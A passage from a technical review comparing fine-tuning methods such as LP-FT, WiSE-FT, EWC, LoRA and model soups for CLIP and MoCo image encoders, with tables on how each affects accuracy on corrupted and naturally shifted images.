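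FTP, which limits how much fine-tuning can change each layer's weights, was not part of the comparison. Its designers tested it on corrupted images from PASCAL, but with a Swin transformer, which is not a CLIP-style encoder.

### Natural shifts predict little about corruptions

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran the same methods on both DomainNet and CIFAR-100-C. LoRA beat plain fine-tuning by 7.5 points on unfamiliar DomainNet styles but lost to it by 2.6 on CIFAR-100-C. PACE beat plain fine-tuning by 10.0 points on DomainNet and lost by 2.9 on CIFAR-100-C. Across the 14 trained models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the two tests is only about 0.17. The rank correlation between clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 accuracy is about 0.87.

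Zero-shot CLIP already recognises sketches and paintings well, so a method can score highly on DomainNet by changing the model little. CIFAR-100-C consists of corrupted copies of small photographs, which zero-shot CLIP handles less well, so the model has more to gain from learning the task. The two benchmarks also differ in both dataset and type of shift, so a fairer comparison would test the same fine-tuned models on both natural and corrupted versions of the same classes.

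Better recognition may also explain most of the soup's advantage on corrupted images. After plain fine-tuning, the odds of a correct answer are 8.7 to 1 on clean images and 1.36 to 1 on corrupted ones, a ratio of about 0.16. If the same ratio applied to the soup, its clean accuracy of 91.1% would correspond to 61.5% on corrupted images. That would account for 3.9 points of its 5.4-point lead over plain fine-tuning, leaving 1.5 points as a possible gain in robustness. The same calculation leaves 1.2 points for GMixout.

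Plain fine-tuning made CLIP more robust on this test by one measure and less robust by another. Accuracy on corrupted images was 52% of clean accuracy for the zero-shot model and 64% after fine-tuning, but the odds of a correct answer on corrupted images fell from 28% to 16% of the clean odds. Deciding between these measures would require a set of ordinary CIFAR-100 models, to show how much accuracy under corruption to expect at each level of clean accuracy.

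### Head-first training gives mixed results

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested LP-FT more fully in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. They fine-tuned on three tasks, then applied two sets of corruptions to the ordinary test images: the 15 standard ones, and ten that Mintun and colleagues chose to look different from those. Only the DomainNet experiment used CLIP. The other two used a MoCo ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

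The last column compares each fine-tuned encoder's features with the original's, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

| Task and encoder | Method | Clean | 15 standard corruptions | Ten other corruptions | Similarity to original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches, CLIP ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 89.1% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 1.00 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 76.1% | 51.9% | 27.4% | 0.61 |
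| | LP-FT | 89.9% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 0.92 |
| Living-17, MoCo ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 95.2% | 70.1% | 73.8% | 1.00 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 95.2% | 70.1% | 71.6% | 0.78 |
| | LP-FT | 96.4% | 74.3% | 76.7% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 91.4% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 1.00 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 95.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| | LP-FT | 94.4% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 0.79 |

With CLIP, LP-FT beat plain fine-tuning by 11.6 points on the standard corruptions. This is weak evidence that LP-FT protects against corruption specifically, because it was also 13.7 points more accurate on clean sketches, a task that plain fine-tuning had not learned well. The comparison with the linear probe is more informative because the two methods had almost the same clean accuracy. LP-FT beat the probe by 3.2 points on the standard corruptions but gained nothing on the other ten corruptions.

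On Living-17, LP-FT gained about four points on the standard corruptions and one on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it lost five points on the standard corruptions and nearly eight on the other corruptions, even though it changed the features less than plain fine-tuning did. So reducing feature distortion doesn't reliably protect accuracy on corrupted images.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the encoder has to change for each task. Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, which the MoCo encoder had already trained on, so its features needed little adjustment. They needed much more for CIFAR-10's small images. This explanation fits the CIFAR-100-C results for CLIP, where methods that restricted changes to the encoder also fell behind on small images.

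### Reliance on simple cues

Besides feature distortion, *simplicity bias* may also make a model fragile. Neural networks tend to rely on simple cues, such as texture or background, when these are enough to predict the training labels. They may then ignore more complicated cues that would still work on corrupted images.

To test whether models relied on an easy cue, Trivedi and colleagues joined each CIFAR-10 image to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but the digit usually matched it, so a bird usually came with a 2. The digit is much easier to learn than the photograph. They then tested the models on STL photographs paired with random digits, where a model that relied on the digits would do badly. All the models started from the MoCo ResNet-50.

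| Training digits that matched the class | Plain fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.2% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| 99% | 36.3% | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 27.0% | 77.0% | 75.5% |

LP-FT still relied on the digits, though far less than plain fine-tuning did. When every training digit had matched, its accuracy on STL photographs was 95.9% with matching digits and 75.5% with random ones. In that case, the second stage of training also made the model slightly more dependent on the digits than the linear probe was.

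It is unclear how much simplicity bias affects robustness to noise and blur. Plain fine-tuning depended most on the digits, yet on ordinary CIFAR-10 with the same encoder it was more accurate than LP-FT on corrupted images. The digits are an artificial cue that ordinary CIFAR-10 images lack, and the simple cues in real photographs may be more or less robust to corruption than the complex ones.

### Making the probing stage harder

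Trivedi and colleagues tried to reduce simplicity bias by making the first stage of LP-FT harder. Two of their three variants perturb the frozen encoder's features, not the images. The third trains several sparse linear probes together and averages them.

The most successful variant used virtual adversarial training. For an image with features $h$, let $p(h)$ be the head's predicted probabilities. The method finds the small change $\delta$ that alters them most, then trains the head to give similar predictions with and without it:

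$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\text{KL}\big(p(h)\,\Vert\,p(h+\delta)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \ell\big(p(h),y\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(h)\,\Vert\,p(h+\delta)\big)$$

A two-class head shows why this might reduce reliance on a single cue. If the head's score is $w\cdot h$, a change of length $\epsilon$ in $h$ can move the score by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Suppose two features both equal 1. The weights $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both give a score of 2, but the score can move by up to $2\epsilon$ with the first pair and only about $1.41\epsilon$ with the second. The penalty therefore favours spreading the weight over both features.

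The other feature-based variant, uncertainty-driven perturbation, chooses the change that makes the head's prediction least certain. The table gives accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions after both stages of training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, MoCo | DomainNet sketches, CLIP | Living-17, MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.3% | 51.9% | 70.1% |
| LP-FT | 69.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| LP-FT with uncertainty-driven perturbation | 70.3% | 64.1% | 74.5% |
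| LP-FT with virtual adversarial training | 74.4% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| LP-FT with averaged probes | 70.3% | 63.9% | 74.6% |

The 5.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 only brought LP-FT back to the level of plain fine-tuning. On Mintun and colleagues' ten corruptions, LP-FT remained 2.3 points behind plain fine-tuning. For CLIP, the improvement over ordinary LP-FT was 1.2 points, and on Living-17 there was no improvement.

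The CIFAR-10 gain did not come from a more robust probe. Before the second stage, the probe trained with virtual adversarial training (VAT) scored 67.4% on corrupted images, while the ordinary probe scored 69.1%. The gain also did not come from preserving more of the original features. After fine-tuning, the features' similarity to the originals was 0.78 with the VAT probe and 0.79 with the ordinary one. The VAT probe must have affected what the encoder learned in the second stage, but these experiments do not show how.

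### Remedies on ImageNet-C

ImageNet-RIB tests the remedies on ImageNet-C itself. Hwang and colleagues took the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 already fine-tuned on ImageNet and, in each run, fine-tuned it again on one of the benchmark's smaller datasets. The ImageNet-C averages below cover the five runs that used natural-shift images. They exclude the runs on cartoons and drawings because those images come from the same photographs as ImageNet-C. The last column gives the benchmark's own score, the average change over all eight datasets.

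| Method | ImageNet-C | Change from 63.0% before this round | Average change over eight shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.5% | −47.5 points | −38.1 points |
| EWC | 47.9% | −15.1 points | −12.5 points |
| Visual prompting | 49.6% | −13.4 points | −8.2 points |
| LoRA | 61.2% | −1.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Linear probe | 61.6% | −1.4 points | −2.0 points |

EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, prevented about two thirds of the loss, and LoRA and linear probing prevented nearly all of it. LoRA did this partly by learning little. Fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 raised its accuracy on the training images only from 75.6% to 78.1%, while plain fine-tuning reached 100%.

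Visual prompting keeps the model's weights frozen and adds a learned pattern to every input image. It still lost 13 points on corrupted images, so freezing the weights is not enough to preserve accuracy on them. It beat EWC by four points on the eight-shift score but by less than two on ImageNet-C.

Most of the damage was a loss of general recognition. The runs on ImageNetV2 show this:

| Model | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Expected on ImageNet-C |
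|---|---|---|---|
| Before this round | 85.5% | 63.0% | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.0% | 24.5% | 29% |
| EWC | 80.2% | 51.4% | 54% |
| Linear probe | 84.9% | 62.3% | 62% |

The last column is based on the assumption that corruption reduces each model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor as before this round. On that assumption, plain fine-tuning lost about five points more than expected from its fall in clean accuracy, and EWC lost about three more. The remedies therefore helped on corrupted images mainly by preserving the model's general ability to recognise objects.

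Hwang and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned the OpenAI version of the encoder on ImageNet's validation images, from which ImageNet-C is made. The encoder learned to classify 99.9% of the clean images correctly, but its accuracy on the corrupted versions fell from 62.6% to 45.7%. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2, which contains new clean photographs, fell by almost as much (15.8 points). By contrast, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with AugReg gained 3.2 points on ImageNet-C from the same training.

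The benchmark also tested weight averaging on a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet, without captions, using sharpness-aware minimisation. This model scored 54.6% on ImageNet-C before fine-tuning. Over the same five natural-shift sets, its ImageNet-C accuracy averaged 54.0% after plain fine-tuning, 54.4% with LP-FT, 55.6% with EWC and 57.0% with WiSE-FT, which here mixed the original and fine-tuned weights equally. The mixed model was better on corrupted images than either model alone, the same pattern Wortsman and colleagues found for CLIP under natural shifts.

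### Why WiSE-FT did badly on CLIP in ImageNet-RIB

The eight-shift scores for CLIP look much worse. The table gives them for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, with the methods starting from either the version already fine-tuned on ImageNet or the zero-shot classifier. ImageNet-C is only a small part of each score. A dash means Hwang and colleagues did not test the method from that starting point.

| Method | From the ImageNet-tuned model | From the zero-shot model |
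|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −38.0 points | −31.2 points |
| LP-FT | −36.9 points | – |
| Learning without forgetting | −33.1 points | −24.9 points |
| FLYP | – | −30.9 points |
| WiSE-FT, equal mix | −18.1 points | −14.4 points |
| Model soup | −16.0 points | −11.3 points |
| EWC | −12.7 points | −8.8 points |
| LoRA | −3.6 points | −49.2 points |
| Linear probe | −2.0 points | – |
| Plain fine-tuning with AdamW and a low learning rate | −5.7 points | −0.9 points |

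Unlike the soup on CIFAR-100, the one in this table is an equal average of the original model and three fine-tuned models, one each from plain fine-tuning, EWC and learning without forgetting. LoRA went from one of the best methods to the worst when the starting point changed, and Hwang and colleagues don't explain why.

FLYP made almost no difference for OpenAI's encoder. It reduced the loss from 32.5 to 26.0 points for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, but increased it from 25.7 to 28.7 points for SigLIP 2.

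WiSE-FT did poorly because one of the two models it averaged was badly damaged. Choosing at random between the original and fine-tuned models for each image would give an average change of −19.0 points from the ImageNet-tuned start, and WiSE-FT's average change was −18.1. For the LAION-2B encoder, WiSE-FT did worse than random choice would, at −21.6 against −19.1. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging always did at least as well as random choice, but their fine-tuning was much gentler. The large steps in ImageNet-RIB may have moved the weights out of the region where averaging works.

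Hwang and colleagues also searched for the best WiSE-FT ratio. Their formula is

$$W = \alpha\,W_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{FT}}$$

so their $\alpha$ is the share given to the *original* weights, the reverse of Wortsman and colleagues' convention. The best value for OpenAI's ImageNet-tuned encoder was 0.9, which is $\alpha = 0.1$ in the usual notation. This improved the score from −18.1 to −1.6.

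Hwang and colleagues point out that they used the test results to choose the ratio behind that figure, so a user could not count on finding the same one. The best ratio was also the largest share of original weights they tried, and a model that never undergoes the second round of fine-tuning scores exactly zero on this measure. The search therefore found no mixture that improved on leaving the model alone, and they did not report how well the best mixture performed on the fine-tuning task.

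Hwang and colleagues reran plain fine-tuning with AdamW and a low learning rate, but they did not rerun the remedies. From the zero-shot start, plain fine-tuning with these settings beat every remedy in the table, and the model still fitted 99.6% of the fine-tuning images. The benchmark's ranking therefore mainly shows which methods withstand unsuitable training settings. It cannot show whether WiSE-FT, FLYP or EWC would still help after gentle fine-tuning, when there is less damage to prevent.

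### Protecting natural robustness while training on corruptions

The remedies may also be useful in the opposite direction, to stop training on corrupted images from harming accuracy under natural shifts. ImageNet-RIB tests this when it uses ImageNet-C as the fine-tuning set. For the LAION-2B encoder, its scores suggest a modest loss: −12.9 points with plain fine-tuning, −2.0 with linear probing and −1.7 with EWC. But those averages include cartoons and drawings of the photographs the model has just trained on. Leaving them out shows a larger cost:

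| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, the training set | Average change over the five natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this round | 63% | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100% | −27 points |
| Linear probe | 93% | −10 points |
| EWC | 74% | −4 points |

EWC protected natural robustness best but learned least from the corrupted images. The middle column gives accuracy on images the models had trained on, so it partly reflects memorization and does not show how well each model would handle new corrupted photographs. Even the linear probe, whose encoder was frozen, lost ten points under natural shifts, so fitting a classifier to corrupted photographs can by itself reduce accuracy on sketches and unusual photographs.

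### The results side by side

The table below collects the main comparisons. For LAION-2B, the entire gain over zero-shot comes from the earlier round of fine-tuning on ImageNet. A dash marks a missing zero-shot score. The MoCo encoder and the ImageNet-only transformer have no text encoder, so they cannot classify zero-shot, and Trivedi and colleagues did not report a zero-shot score for CLIP. The last two rows are averages over eight shifts, so they are weak evidence about corruption alone.

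| Remedy | Test | Model | Gain over plain fine-tuning | Gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model soup | CIFAR-100-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | +5.4 points | +29.7 points |
| GMixout | CIFAR-100-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | +4.5 points | +28.8 points |
| Mixout | CIFAR-100-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | −1.9 points | +22.4 points |
| LoRA | CIFAR-100-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | −2.6 points | +21.7 points |
| LP-FT | CIFAR-100-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | −14.6 points | +9.7 points |
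| LP-FT | Corrupted DomainNet sketches | CLIP ResNet-50 | +11.6 points | – |
| LP-FT with virtual adversarial training | Corrupted DomainNet sketches | CLIP ResNet-50 | +12.8 points | – |
| LP-FT | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | MoCo ResNet-50 | −5.1 points | – |
| LP-FT with virtual adversarial training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | MoCo ResNet-50 | +0.1 points | – |
| LoRA | ImageNet-C | LAION-2B ViT-B/16 | +45.7 points | +18.2 points |
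| EWC | ImageNet-C | LAION-2B ViT-B/16 | +32.4 points | +4.9 points |
| WiSE-FT | ImageNet-C | ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet | +3.0 points | – |
| WiSE-FT | Eight shifts, including ImageNet-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | +16.8 points | −14.4 points |
| FLYP | Eight shifts, including ImageNet-C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | +0.3 points | −30.9 points |
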